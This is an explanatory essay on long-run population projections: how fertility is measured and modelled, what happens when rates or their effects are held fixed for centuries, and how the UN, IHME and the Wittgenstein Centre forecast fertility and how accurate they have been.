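# Should the effects of birth rates be held fixed in long-run population scenarios?

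## What a long-run population scenario holds fixed

A long-run population scenario is a calculation of how many people will live in a country or the world over the coming decades or centuries, and how old they will be. Demographers build these scenarios from assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Economists, climate scientists and governments use the results to estimate future output, pension costs, food demand or greenhouse gas emissions. In every scenario, the modeller chooses some numbers and holds them fixed. For example, someone estimating a country's pension bill for 2080 might let the number of pensioners change every year but keep the number of children per woman, the retirement age and the pace of technical progress at today's levels. These choices can change the estimate substantially.

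### Measuring births

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she had children at the average rate for women of that age in one given year. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College explains that the 2025 rate for the United States is the sum of the average number of children women had that year at each age from 15 to 44. The result describes a hypothetical life, because no real woman goes through all those ages in one year.

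The cohort birth rate is the average number of children that women born in the same year have over their lives, and nobody knows it for certain until those women are too old to have more. It differs from the total fertility rate when women change the timing of their births. Suppose every woman still has two children, but the average age at birth rises by one year over ten years. Births that would have fallen within ten years now spread over about eleven, so the total fertility rate drops to around 1.8 while the cohort rate stays at 2. When postponement stops, the total fertility rate recovers by itself. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, argue that cohort rates deserve more attention in explaining the recent decline, because they show childlessness rising from one cohort to the next. The choice of measure also affects whether fertility is reported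 as a record low. Pew Research Center found that American fertility hit a record low in 2024 on two of three measures.

Some economic studies use a rougher measure, the crude birth rate, which is the number of births in a year per 100 people (or per 1,000 in other studies). It depends on how many people are of childbearing age as well as on how many children they have.

Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself without migration. It is about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young, and higher elsewhere. It is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls don't live through their childbearing years.

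The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates the world's total fertility rate at 2.25 in 2024 and projects that it will fall to 2.1 in the late 2040s. World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN Population Division still listed this revision, its newest, as its flagship report in autumn 2026. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (*Terra Incognita*, 2026) think the UN fertility figure is out of date and humanity is probably below replacement already. The news article *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports their estimate that the world fertility rate is at most 2.19 in 2026, against a replacement level of about 2.2. They warn against naming an exact year for the drop below replacement, because the margin of error in the data is wider than that gap.

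### One step of a projection

According to *A Guide to Global Population Projections* (O'Neill, Balk and colleagues, 2001), all long-term global population projections use the cohort-component method. The modeller sorts the starting population by age and sex, then moves each group forward to the next age using assumed death rates. The modeller then adds babies using assumed birth rates at each age, adjusts for migration, and repeats the process. Real projections use age groups of five years or one year, but three groups are enough to show how the method works.

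A hypothetical population of 600 people has 300 young (0 to 24), 200 middle-aged (25 to 49) and 100 old (50 to 74), and half of each group is female. During each 25-year step, nobody migrates, all the young survive into the middle group, four in five of the middle group survive into old age, and all the old die. Women have one child, on average, during the step they begin in the young group and one more during the step they begin in the middle group. This total of two is exactly replacement level here because half the babies are girls and all of them grow up.

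After one step, the 300 young people are now middle-aged. Of the 200 people who were middle-aged, 160 are now old. The 150 young women and 100 middle-aged women have had one child each, so there are 250 new young people. The total population is 710.

The table also shows the same population with a fertility rate of 1.4, or 0.7 children per woman in each of the two steps. The last column is the dependency ratio, the number of people too old or too young to work per person of working age, which here means the middle group.

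| | Young | Middle | Old | Total | Dependency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 300 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 2.0 |
| After 25 years, fertility 2.0 | 250 | 300 | 160 | 710 | 1.4 |
| After 25 years, fertility 1.4 | 175 | 300 | 160 | 635 | 1.1 |
| After 50 years, fertility 2.0 | 275 | 250 | 240 | 765 | 2.1 |
| After 50 years, fertility 1.4 | 166 | 175 | 240 | 581 | 2.3 |

At replacement fertility, the population still grows and eventually settles near 750, a quarter above where it started. This is population momentum: the growth or decline that continues after fertility changes, because of the ages of people already alive. Even at a fertility rate of 1.4, the total rises for 25 years before it falls. Likewise, a population with few young women can keep shrinking for decades after its fertility recovers.

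The number of old people after 50 years is 240 in both cases, since all of them were alive at the start. Fertility changes only the number of workers supporting them. Lower fertility reduces the dependency ratio at first, because there are fewer children to support, but raises it later, when the missing children would have been workers. Economists call the favourable period the demographic dividend. The United Nations expects about 100 countries and areas to go through at least part of it between now and 2054.

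The UN measures momentum with a projection in which fertility moves immediately to replacement level, death rates stay constant and nobody migrates. Any growth that remains comes from the age structure. By this measure, momentum accounts for about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the increase in world population up to 2054. Falling death rates account for another 19 per cent, and fertility for almost nothing.

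O'Neill and colleagues point out that a projected population depends entirely on the starting population and the assumed rates, so any error has to come from the starting data or the assumptions, not the arithmetic.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

A scenario is a chosen set of assumptions, a projection is what follows from them, and a forecast is a statement of what is expected to happen. The figure of 581 people in the last row of the table is a correct projection even if no real population ever has a fertility rate of 1.4 for fifty years.

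In practice, the terms "projection" and "forecast" overlap. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) says the UN's numbers are "projections, not predictions". Yet the UN also gives an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak this century, which is a forecast. Readers mostly treat the UN's medium scenario as a forecast too. The UN has also long published a constant-fertility scenario, in which every country keeps its present fertility rate. O'Neill and colleagues call it illustrative. It is meant to show where today's rates lead, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not coming true.

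Companies doing market research generally want the single most likely number, while people who study climate or energy need a range of scenarios that runs for a century or more. A scenario made for the researchers doesn't serve the companies well.

### From births to outcomes and back

A full long-run scenario is a loop. The fertility rate determines the size and age of the population. Population then affects outcomes such as output, the number of new ideas, tax revenue, land use and emissions. Those outcomes may in turn change how many children people have. A modeller can choose independently whether to hold something fixed at each of these three links.

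Holding the fertility rate fixed means that births per woman do not change over the period. A close relative of this appears in the St. Louis Fed's *Declining Birth Rates and Global Population Change* (2026), where the economists B. Ravikumar and Guillaume Vandenbroucke asked how many people there would be if birth rates had never fallen. They ranked countries by income in 1960, left out China, and computed each year's population like this:

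next year's population = this year's population × (1 + birth rate − death rate + net migration rate)

The scenario keeps the crude birth rate at its 1960 value and lets death and migration rates follow the historical record. The poorest fifth of countries then has 5.5 billion people in 2023 instead of the actual 2.6 billion, and the richest fifth has 1.2 billion instead of 798 million. The exercise shows how much the fall in birth rates mattered, but it also holds death rates to their historical path, which comes from a world in which birth rates did fall. A population with billions more children would have been much younger, so its crude death rate would have been different.

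Holding an effect fixed means using a number that links births to an outcome, and not letting that number change over time or in response to anything. Emissions are the simplest case:

emissions = population × emissions per person

If emissions per person stay at 5 tonnes a year, a world of 10 billion people emits 50 billion tonnes and a world of 9 billion emits 45 billion, so ten per cent fewer people always means ten per cent less pollution. Many studies partly relax this assumption by letting emissions per person change over time, but not with population. O'Neill and colleagues describe research on environmental change that uses population projections "simply to scale per capita trends". In such studies, the modeller sets a falling path for emissions per person in advance and uses the same path whether the world has 6 billion people or 12 billion.

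Holding the feedback fixed means that outcomes don't influence births. Fertility is then exogenous, or set from outside the model. It would be endogenous if other parts of the model determined it. The usual global projections treat fertility as exogenous, even when it changes a great deal. For many countries where women have fewer than two children on average, the UN assumes a slight rebound in the years ahead, and this rebound is the same whether housing becomes cheap or expensive. O'Neill and colleagues noted in 2001 that the US National Research Council had recently called the feedback from environmental damage to population growth an underdeveloped subject.

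A little algebra shows what the feedback does. Suppose something lowers births by an amount D, and each birth lost changes the conditions for raising children in a way that leads people to have f fewer births on top (or more births, if f is negative). Ignoring the delay between generations, the total fall in births is

D ÷ (1 − f)

If f = 0, the total is D, as in a standard projection. If f = −0.25, perhaps because smaller generations find cheaper houses and better wages, an initial fall of 10 births shrinks to 8. If f = 0.25, perhaps because small families become the norm and towns close their schools, the same fall grows to about 13.

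Most projections leave the feedback out, which sets it to zero, because nobody has a reliable number for it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick take the stronger position that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1", in an abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). That is a claim about the world, so evidence can count against it.

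Economists also make simplifying assumptions. Jones (2022) observes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that models in which people discover new ideas typically assume a constant or growing population. These models therefore can't show the effects of a shrinking population.

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of fewer births is the change in an outcome if everything else stays the same. The total effect also includes the responses of capital, technology, policy and behaviour. People often quote the direct effect as though it were the total, but the two can even have opposite signs.

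Suppose that low birth rates leave a country with 10 per cent fewer people of working age than it would otherwise have had. A common textbook formula for output is

output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

multiplied by a term for technology, which stays constant here. With the same factories, roads and offices, and 10 per cent fewer workers, output falls by 6.8 per cent. It falls by less than the workforce because each remaining worker has more equipment, and output per worker goes up by 3.6 per cent. That is the direct effect, and on living standards it looks like good news.

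Some factories and offices then no longer earn enough to be worth replacing, because there are fewer workers to use them, and investors let them wear out. Once capital has also fallen by 10 per cent, output is down by the full 10 per cent and output per worker is back where it started.

Behaviour may respond as well. If employers short of staff draw more people into work and the share of working-age people with jobs rises from 70 to 74 per cent, the workforce shrinks by about 5 per cent instead of 10. Governments might also raise the retirement age. Firms might buy labour-saving technology, which would raise output per worker, but a smaller population might produce fewer inventors, which would lower it. The International Monetary Fund's article *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) calls the outcome of falling fertility ambiguous for this kind of reason. It weighs risks to innovation,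 workforce size and social safety nets against higher participation in work, resources freed for other uses and less pressure on the environment.

These responses happen at different speeds. A person can take a job within weeks, a country's stock of buildings and machines takes decades to adjust, and a shortage of inventors might take generations to show up in living standards. A fixed number that causes little error in a projection to 2040 may be badly wrong in one to 2300.

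## What happens when the fertility rate is held constant for centuries

Over a few decades, population growth depends mostly on the ages of people already alive. Over a few centuries it depends mostly on the fertility rate, because the effect multiplies with each generation. If women have F children on average and replacement level is 2.1, then

next generation = this generation × (F ÷ 2.1)

If the fertility rate F stays constant, the population after n generations is (F ÷ 2.1)^n times its original size. A generation is the average age at which mothers give birth, about 30 years, so 300 years is ten generations. At a fertility rate of 1.8, each generation is 86 per cent as large as the one before, and after ten generations 21 per cent of the population is left. At a rate of 1.5, the share left is 3.5 per cent.

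| Fertility rate | Each generation relative to the last | Population after 300 years (start = 100) | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.4 | halves in 37 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.5 | halves in 62 years |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 21 | halves in 135 years |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | 100 | no change |
| 2.35 | 1.12 | 308 | doubles in 185 years |
| 4.0 | 1.90 | about 63,000 | doubles in 32 years |

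Small errors in the rate grow too. A small percentage change in the fertility rate changes the final population by about that percentage multiplied by the number of generations. Using 1.82 instead of 1.80 raises the population after ten generations by more than 10 per cent.

The rule leaves out the starting age structure and any increase in lifespans. The result also depends on the length of a generation. If mothers give birth at an average age of 25 rather than 30, there are twelve generations in 300 years instead of ten, and a fertility rate of 1.8 leaves 16 per cent of the starting population instead of 21 per cent. Later childbearing therefore slows a decline even when women have the same number of children.

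### Settling slightly above or below replacement

The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) projects the population of 228 countries and areas over three centuries. Its medium scenario varies fertility over time. Each country's fertility moves towards 1.85 children per woman, rising where it is already lower, and returns to replacement level after roughly a century below it. World population peaks at 9.2 billion in 2075, falls to 8.4 billion a century later and reaches 9.0 billion in 2300. The slight growth at the end comes from longer lives. The projections set no upper limit on life expectancy, which by 2300 is between 87 and 106 years, depending on the country.

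In the low and high scenarios, fertility eventually settles at a constant 1.85 or 2.35, a quarter of a child below or above 2.1. World population in 2300 is then 2.3 billion in the low scenario and 36.4 billion in the high one, a nearly sixteenfold difference from half a child per woman. The high scenario lies further from the medium one because the UN expected replacement level to fall to about 2.05 as fewer people die young, which puts 2.35 about 0.3 above replacement and 1.85 only 0.2 below it.

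The simple rule fits these results well. In the last century of the projection, the population grows by 0.54 per cent a year in the high scenario and shrinks by 0.32 per cent a year in the low one. With replacement fertility at 2.05 children per woman and a generation of 28 years, the rule gives annual growth of 0.49 per cent and an annual decline of 0.37 per cent. Longer lives raise both growth rates by about 0.05 percentage points, which accounts for the difference.

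*Dimensions of global population projections* notes that all three of these long-run fertility rates are very close to replacement level. The UN's "low" rate of 1.85 was well above the rates of 1.1 to 1.2 that Spain, the Czech Republic and Hong Kong already had in the late 1990s. So the bottom of the range, 2.3 billion, assumed fertility only slightly below replacement. A later probabilistic study, which Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* summarises, has a 95 per cent range of 2.3 to 25.8 billion for the same year.

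### When every country keeps its own rate

The UN also ran a scenario that held each country's fertility at its 1995–2000 rate, and world population reached 44 billion in 2100 and 244 billion in 2150. If the whole world had instead kept a single rate of 2.83, the average at the time, the simple rule would give only about 27 billion people in 2150.

The gap arises because fertility differs between countries. Suppose a world has 900 million people in countries where fertility stays at 1.68, so that each generation is 0.8 times the size of the last, and 100 million in countries where it stays at 4.2, so that each generation is twice the size of the last.

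| Generation | Low-fertility countries (millions) | High-fertility countries (millions) | World (millions) | World fertility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 720 | 200 | 920 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 576 | 400 | 976 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 461 | 800 | 1,261 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 369 | 1,600 | 1,969 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 295 | 3,200 | 3,495 | 3.99 |

In this scenario, the world's fertility rate starts below replacement and its population shrinks for one generation. By the fifth generation, the world's fertility rate has doubled, even though the rate within each group of countries has not changed. The high-fertility countries have grown from a tenth of the population to more than nine-tenths, so the world's population now grows at close to their rate.

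Once each country's age structure has settled, the world's growth rate rises each year by the variance of the countries' growth rates, weighted by population. If half the world's people live in countries growing by 3 per cent a year and half in countries that aren't growing, world growth starts at 1.5 per cent and at first rises by about 0.02 percentage points a year. Because a variance can't be negative, world growth can't slow down while the countries' rates stay fixed.

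The United Nations' *World demographic trends* (2011) includes a projection that holds both fertility and death rates at their 2005–2010 levels in every country. The world's fertility rate rises from 2.6 to 6.2 by 2300. World life expectancy falls from 68 to 53 years, even though it does not fall in any country, because the countries with the highest death rates are also growing fastest.

#### 1.34 trillion or 134 trillion?

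The UN has published two world population totals for 2300 under its 2004 constant-fertility scenario, one a hundred times the other. The report (United Nations, 2004) gives 134 trillion, as does a UN press release from December 2003, when the results first came out. The press release that launched the report in November 2004 gives 1.34 trillion. In an essay printed in the report, the Princeton demographer Charles Westoff writes that Africa would have 115 trillion people, or 86 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 134 trillion.

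The earlier years of the projection also rule out the smaller number, 1.34 trillion. World population grows by about 2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2100, and by 3.5 per cent a year between 2100 and 2150, when it rises from 44 to 244 billion. To reach only 1.34 trillion in 2300, growth would then have to drop to 1.1 per cent a year, in a scenario where fertility does not fall in any country and people live longer and longer. If growth stayed at 3.5 per cent, the population would reach about 42 trillion. Reaching 134 trillion takes growth of 4.3 per cent, which is possible because Uganda's fertility rate at the time of the projection, 7.1, is enough for growth of about 4.5 per cent a year once few people die young. The press release of November 2004 almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point.

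Such a total goes out of date quickly. In its 2011 projections, the United Nations started from fertility rates only ten years newer and arrived at 34 trillion people in 2300, a quarter of the earlier figure, with 31 trillion of them in Africa. Holding death rates constant as well brought the total down to 3.5 trillion. The UN has used these numbers to argue that high fertility can't continue.

### Sustained low fertility

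The medium scenario of 2004 assumes that countries return to replacement fertility. Westoff found this unreasonable and objected in his essay that they do so "as if some magnetic force were present". Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013) also questioned the assumption, since fertility in Europe had been below replacement for several decades. A chart in Demographic Research's *Inside the Cover* shows their alternative, in which the world reaches a chosen fertility rate between 2030 and 2050 and keeps it until 2300, while life expectancy rises to a maximum of 90, 100 or 120 years.

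Varying the maximum lifespan is a sensible test because longer lives can make up for missing births, though only once. If everyone lived to 120 instead of 90, a population with a steady number of births would be a third larger. A shrinking population would gain more because its oldest generations are its largest, and at a fertility rate of 1.5 the gain would be about 60 per cent. The population would then keep shrinking at the same speed as before, so thirty extra years of life would delay the decline by a little over 40 years.

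Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, updated this work with newer data. Their projections follow the UN's 2022 medium projection, without migration, until 2100. After that, birth rates in each country move by 3 per cent every five years until all countries have the same fertility rate, and life expectancy rises to 100. Leaving out migration changes the world total in 2100 by only 0.12 per cent. Changing the speed of convergence or raising life expectancy to 120 makes little difference to the results.

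If world fertility converges to 1.2 births per woman, East Asia's rate today, annual births fall from about 135 million in 2022 to 10 million in 2280. World population drops below 1 billion in 2340 and below 500 million in 2380. That halving takes 40 years, close to the 37 years in the first table. Convergence to 1.4 postpones the fall below 1 billion by only 30 years, to 2370.

The central case uses a fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020. About a third of the world's people live in countries with lower fertility than that, so the scenario assumes that fertility will rise in many places. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and in this scenario only about 26 billion more will be, so about four-fifths of all births would already have happened.

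If fertility stays below replacement, the total number of future births is finite. A rate of 1.66 implies that births fall by 0.7 per cent a year, so the total still to come is this year's births divided by 0.007. As a rough check, suppose that there are 120 million births a year until 2100, or about 9 billion in all, and that births then fall by 0.7 per cent a year. The years after 2100 add 120 million ÷ 0.007, or 17 billion, for a total of 26 billion.

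Spears and colleagues also ran a second set of scenarios, which had no precedent in long-term projections. In these, fertility falls and then climbs back to replacement level, and the population settles at a constant size that depends heavily on when the climb begins. If it begins in 2125, world population settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, and fertility was low in the meantime, the figure is between 2 and 4 billion. In the 1.66 case, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 per cent smaller, and a delay of 30 years makes it 19 per cent smaller.

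At a fertility rate of 1.66 and a replacement level of 2.05, each generation is 81 per cent as large as the last, so each generation of delay in returning to replacement leaves the eventual population 19 per cent smaller. A return to replacement stops the decline, but the population would need a period of fertility above replacement to regain its earlier size.

### Does low fertility threaten the far future?

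In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears use these projections to criticise a common picture of humanity's future. They address longtermists, who hold that improving lives in the far future should be a priority because so many people could live then. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the idea by imagining ten billion people alive on Earth at any time for 500 million years. If each drawing of a person stood for ten billion lives, he would need five million drawings. Geruso and Spears reply that three would be enough if the fertility rate stayed at 1.66.

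The choice of fertility rate hardly affects the conclusion. The share of all births that are already in the past is 77 per cent if fertility converges to 1.8 and 86 per cent if it converges to 1.0. The shares are close partly because the scenarios are identical until 2100, and a large part of the remaining births come before then.

They argue that low fertility could not only reduce the number of people who ever live but also prevent humanity from having a long future, even if no catastrophe starts the decline. Fertility rates that are normal today would, if held constant, lead to a much smaller population within a few centuries. That population might be unable to sustain a complex modern economy, and a disaster that a large population would survive might wipe it out. They present this as a risk, not a certainty. Their argument doesn't require fertility to stay low forever, and they admit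 there is "something silly about following the projection down forever".

How many centuries it takes to reach a dangerous point depends on which danger is meant. Geruso and Spears use 10 million births a year, a number they call arbitrary, to mark the point where economic complexity might be at risk. They add that the world last had so few births around 800 BCE. This comparison makes the future population seem smaller than it would be. In the scenario with a fertility rate of 1.2, more than a billion people are still alive when births fall to 10 million, because people live to about 100. In 800 BCE, the same number of births sustained a far smaller population because most lives were short.

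Extinction becomes a serious worry at much smaller populations. The world's population would take nearly 400 years to fall from 10 billion to 10 million at a fertility rate of 1.2, and nearly a thousand years at 1.66. The decline could endanger the economy much sooner, depending on how many people a modern economy needs, which the projections don't measure. Spears and colleagues note that the cohort-component method was not designed to describe what happens when the population becomes very small.

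### Can a rate stay constant for centuries?

The obvious objection is that no fertility rate has ever stayed the same for centuries, and there is no reason to expect one to. The UN's demographers themselves called any projection of 100 years or more "little more than guesses". In another essay in the 2004 report, John Wilmoth, then a demographer at Berkeley, wrote that he did not believe fertility would stay below replacement for more than a few decades in any large society. His main example was the United States, where fertility had recovered to an average of 2.05 in the 1990s. By 2020 it had fallen to 1.66, which weakens his example, although sixteen years is a short time to test a claim about decades.

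Wilmoth also argued that such projections are still worth running because they can show that some assumptions that look harmless over thirty years are impossible over three hundred. For example, extending a falling death rate in a straight line eventually gives fewer than zero deaths. Holding fertility at 7 children per woman also leads to an impossible result. Westoff recalls that the demographer Ansley Coale calculated what would happen if the population grew by 2 per cent a year for 5,000 years, and got a solid ball of human flesh expanding at the speed of light. Births would have to fall or deaths rise long before that.

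Population decline has no physical limit comparable to the one that rules out permanent growth. A fertility rate of 1.5 can continue until nobody is left, and only a change in how many children people have would stop the decline before then.

The argument about low fertility also does not require a constant rate. Population after ten generations is the starting population multiplied by ten ratios, one for each generation, so a varying rate has the same effect as a constant rate at its geometric average. To avoid a large decline, fertility must average close to 2.1, and a late return to that level stops the decline but does not reverse it. Five generations at 1.5 followed by five at 2.1 leave 19 per cent of the original population. For the population to return to its original size in those last five generations, women would need to have 2.94 children each, slightly more than the world average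 in the late 1990s.

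## How forecasters let fertility change, and how accurate they have been

Forecasters of world population don't expect today's birth rates to last for centuries. The best-known global forecasts come from the United Nations, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which works with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). All three use the cohort-component method, so their results differ because of their data and assumptions.

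### How the UN simulates fertility

The UN's model has one part for the move from large families to small ones and another for what comes afterwards. During the decline, countries tend to follow a similar course. Fertility falls slowly at first, fastest when women have four or five children each, and slowly again as it nears two. For each country, the UN fits a curve that gives the expected fall at every level of fertility, and then computes

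fertility next period = fertility now − expected fall at that level + random error

The UN now works in one-year steps, but five-year steps make a shorter example. Suppose a country's curve gives a five-year fall of 0.2 when fertility is 6, 0.5 when it is 4.5 and 0.2 when it is 2.5. If fertility there is now 4.5 children per woman, the expected figure in five years is 4.0, and the random error might make it 3.8 or 4.2.

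A country that has only just begun its fertility decline has too little data to fit its own curve. The UN therefore uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats each country's curve as a variation on a worldwide pattern. Niger's curve depends heavily on data from countries where fertility fell earlier, while Thailand's depends mostly on Thai data. This works well if fertility falls in roughly the same way in late starters as it did in early ones.

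Once the decline is over, fertility drifts around a long-run level:

fertility next period = long-run level + r × (fertility now − long-run level) + random error

The number r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between fertility and its long-run level that remains after each step. In a country with a fertility rate of 1.0, a long-run level of 1.5 and an r of 0.9 for each five-year step, fertility rises, on average, to 1.05 after five years, 1.2 after 25 years and 1.4 after 75 years.

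The UN draws the random errors repeatedly to produce thousands of possible futures for each country's fertility. It does the same for life expectancy and runs the results through the cohort-component method. It then sorts the outcomes to get ranges. If there were 1,000 simulated populations for 2100, dropping the 100 smallest and the 100 largest would leave the 80 per cent range, and the middle value would be the median. The UN's 80 per cent probability of a peak this century is the share of simulations in which population peaks before 2100.

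The uncertainty range for the whole world also depends on whether countries' errors are correlated. If 100 countries of equal size each have a typical error of 10 per cent and the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the typical world error is 1 per cent. If every country errs in the same direction by the same amount, the typical world error is 10 per cent.

Simulated ranges cover random error and uncertainty about the curves, but not the chance that the curves have the wrong shape. The UN's 2022 edition gave a 95 per cent range of 8.9 to 12.4 billion people in 2100, and IHME's central forecast of 8.8 billion lies just below it. According to a summary by the American author Edward Conard, Lo Piano and colleagues ran several kinds of population model with many plausible settings, and the choice of model accounted for up to 98 per cent of the variation in the results. That figure exaggerates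 how far working demographers disagree, because the set included the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey.

### The assumed recovery

Forecasters still assume a fixed long-run level of fertility. In its 2010 edition, the UN set this level at 2.1 births per woman for every country. That was the common view at the time. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026) write in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* that demographers assumed for decades that one region after another would settle at a little over two. Since 2012 the UN has estimated a separate level for each country, mostly below replacement. In the 2024 edition, average fertility in countries past their population peak recovers to about 1.4 by 2100.

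This is a modest recovery, well short of replacement, but it makes a large difference. If fertility stays at 1.0 for three generations, the great-grandchildren's generation is 11 per cent as large as their great-grandparents'. If it climbs steadily from 1.0 to 1.4, averaging about 1.2, the figure is 19 per cent.

In the example above, the formula predicts that fertility will rise over the next five years by 0.02 children per woman in a country at 1.3 and by 0.07 in a country at 0.8. So when fertility falls further than the UN expected and the estimated long-run level stays the same, the next forecast contains a steeper recovery. New data lower that estimate in each edition, but only gradually, because it also draws on decades of earlier data.

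The timing of a change in fertility matters as much as the level fertility reaches. *Peak human* describes the UN's assumption as a sudden change, starting now, in which fertility stops falling or rebounds in many low-fertility countries and falls more slowly in high-fertility ones. If current trends instead continue for ten more years before the UN's assumptions apply, world population peaks at 9.6 billion in 2065 and falls to 8.9 billion by 2100. That peak is about twenty years earlier than in the UN's projection, and the population in 2100 is 1.3 billion smaller.

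### Forecasting from education

The UN's curves use only past fertility, while IHME forecasts fertility from its causes. For each cohort of women, IHME estimates how the number of children they have by age 50 depends on their years of schooling and on whether those who want modern contraception can get it. It then forecasts schooling and access to contraception, and calculates fertility from them. Because the method uses cohort birth rates, postponed births don't distort it. MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* reports that the IHME researchers chose this approach because they thought earlier forecasts relied too heavily on the history of European countries.

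In IHME's 2020 forecast, the world's fertility rate falls from 2.37 in 2017 to 1.66 in 2100, with about 1.2 in Italy and Spain and 1.17 in Poland. The World Economic Forum's *These 23 countries can expect their population to halve by 2100* (2020) lists Spain, Portugal and Thailand among the countries that would lose half their people. In 2024, IHME lowered its forecast of the world rate in 2100 to 1.59. IHME expects more than three-quarters of countries to have fertility below replacement by 2050, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*.

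Forecasters can use an explanatory model to estimate how changes in schooling or contraception would affect population, which they can't do with the UN's model. When IHME assumed that every country met the UN's development goals for schooling and contraception, its forecast of world population in 2100 fell from 8.8 billion to 6.3 billion. This result is only as reliable as the estimated effect of schooling on births, which comes from past cohorts.

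The Wittgenstein Centre also starts from education, but it divides the population itself by schooling as well as by age and sex. Women at each level of schooling have their own fertility rate, so the national rate changes when more girls finish school, even if nothing changes within any group. A hypothetical country shows the effect:

| | Children per woman | Share of women today | Share of women later |
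|---|---|---|---|
| No schooling | 5.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Primary school | 4.5 | 40% | 20% |
| Secondary school or more | 2.5 | 30% | 75% |
| National fertility rate | | 4.2 | 3.05 |

The Centre then writes several stories about the future and turns each into numbers, using demographers' judgements about how far fertility will fall. In a story of rapid development, schooling expands quickly and families shrink. In a story of rivalry between nations, schooling stalls and fertility stays high in poor countries. The first version of these scenarios projected about 7 billion people in 2100 under rapid development and 12.6 billion under rivalry. Climate researchers use the scenarios widely, under the name Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the gap between the two figures isn't a range in the UN's sense. The middle scenario also has a fixed end point, with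 countries eventually converging on about 1.75 children per woman.

| Forecaster | What drives fertility | Peak population | Peak year | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (2024) | Past declines and recoveries | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre/IIASA (2024), middle scenario | Education and scenario stories | 10.1 billion | 2080 | 9.9 billion |
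| IHME (2020) | Women's schooling and contraception | 9.7 billion | 2064 | 8.8 billion |

The differences in fertility behind these totals are small. IHME calculates that an extra 0.1 births per woman would add about 500 million people in 2100, so if fertility alone explained its gap of 1.4 billion with the UN, a difference of less than 0.3 births per woman would be enough. IHME's figures also nearly match the UN's with a ten-year delay, although the two use quite different methods.

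The Wittgenstein Centre's middle figure for world population in 2100 was 9.0 billion in its 2014 projections and has since risen, while the UN's has fallen, so the two are now closer.

All three forecasters let fertility change, but none lets it respond to population size or ageing, so the feedback on births is still fixed at zero.

### Probabilities to 2300

Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, of the University of Washington, extended the UN's method by two centuries in the *International Journal of Forecasting* to help estimate the social cost of carbon. This is the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, which depends on how many people will be alive to suffer it. They combined the statistical model with the judgement of demographic experts because past data provide little information about the 2200s.

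In their median projection, the world has 11.1 billion people at the end of this century. The total falls to 10.4 billion a hundred years later and to 7.5 billion by 2300, when the 95 per cent range runs from 2.3 to 25.8 billion. A lasting difference in fertility of about 30 per cent is enough to produce this elevenfold gap. Over nine generations, a world that averages 2.15 children per woman ends up with about eleven times as many people as one that averages 1.65.

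Between 2200 and 2300, the median shrinks by about 0.33 per cent a year, almost the same rate as in the UN's 2004 low scenario.

The projection is already somewhat out of date, because its median for 2100 is 0.9 billion higher than the UN's 2024 projection. Lowering the median for 2300 in the same proportion gives about 6.9 billion, a tiny correction compared with the range.

### How large the errors have been

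Forecasts of total world population have a good record. In 1958, the UN projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000, about 2 per cent more than its present estimate of roughly 6.17 billion.

The UN's forecasts of births have been much less accurate in some countries. UN demographers predicted about 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, 52 per cent more than the actual figure of about 230,000, as Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. The difference of 120,000 was only about 0.2 per cent of South Korea's population, so it barely affected the accuracy of the forecast total. If births fell short by the same number every year for 25 years, the forecast total would be 3 million people too high, or about 6 per cent, and the entire error would be in the number of young people. An accurate population total is therefore weak evidence that a fertility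 forecast is accurate.

Small misses also occur in many countries at once. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports a comparison by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick in which 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. According to Edward Conard's summary, these countries have high-quality statistics, and births fell short in 33 of them. If errors were unrelated and equally likely in either direction, the chance of so many shortfalls would be about one in two million. Countries share shocks such as the pandemic, so the true probability is higher, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

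The 37 countries account for only about an eighth of the world's births. If births everywhere were 9.3 per cent below the UN's figure, the world fertility rate would be about 2.04 instead of 2.25, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that it is at most 2.19. The countries that matter most for future population growth generally have poor birth records. The UN expects the populations of nine countries, including Angola, Niger and Somalia, to double between 2024 and 2054, and nobody can check its birth estimates there as closely as in South Korea.

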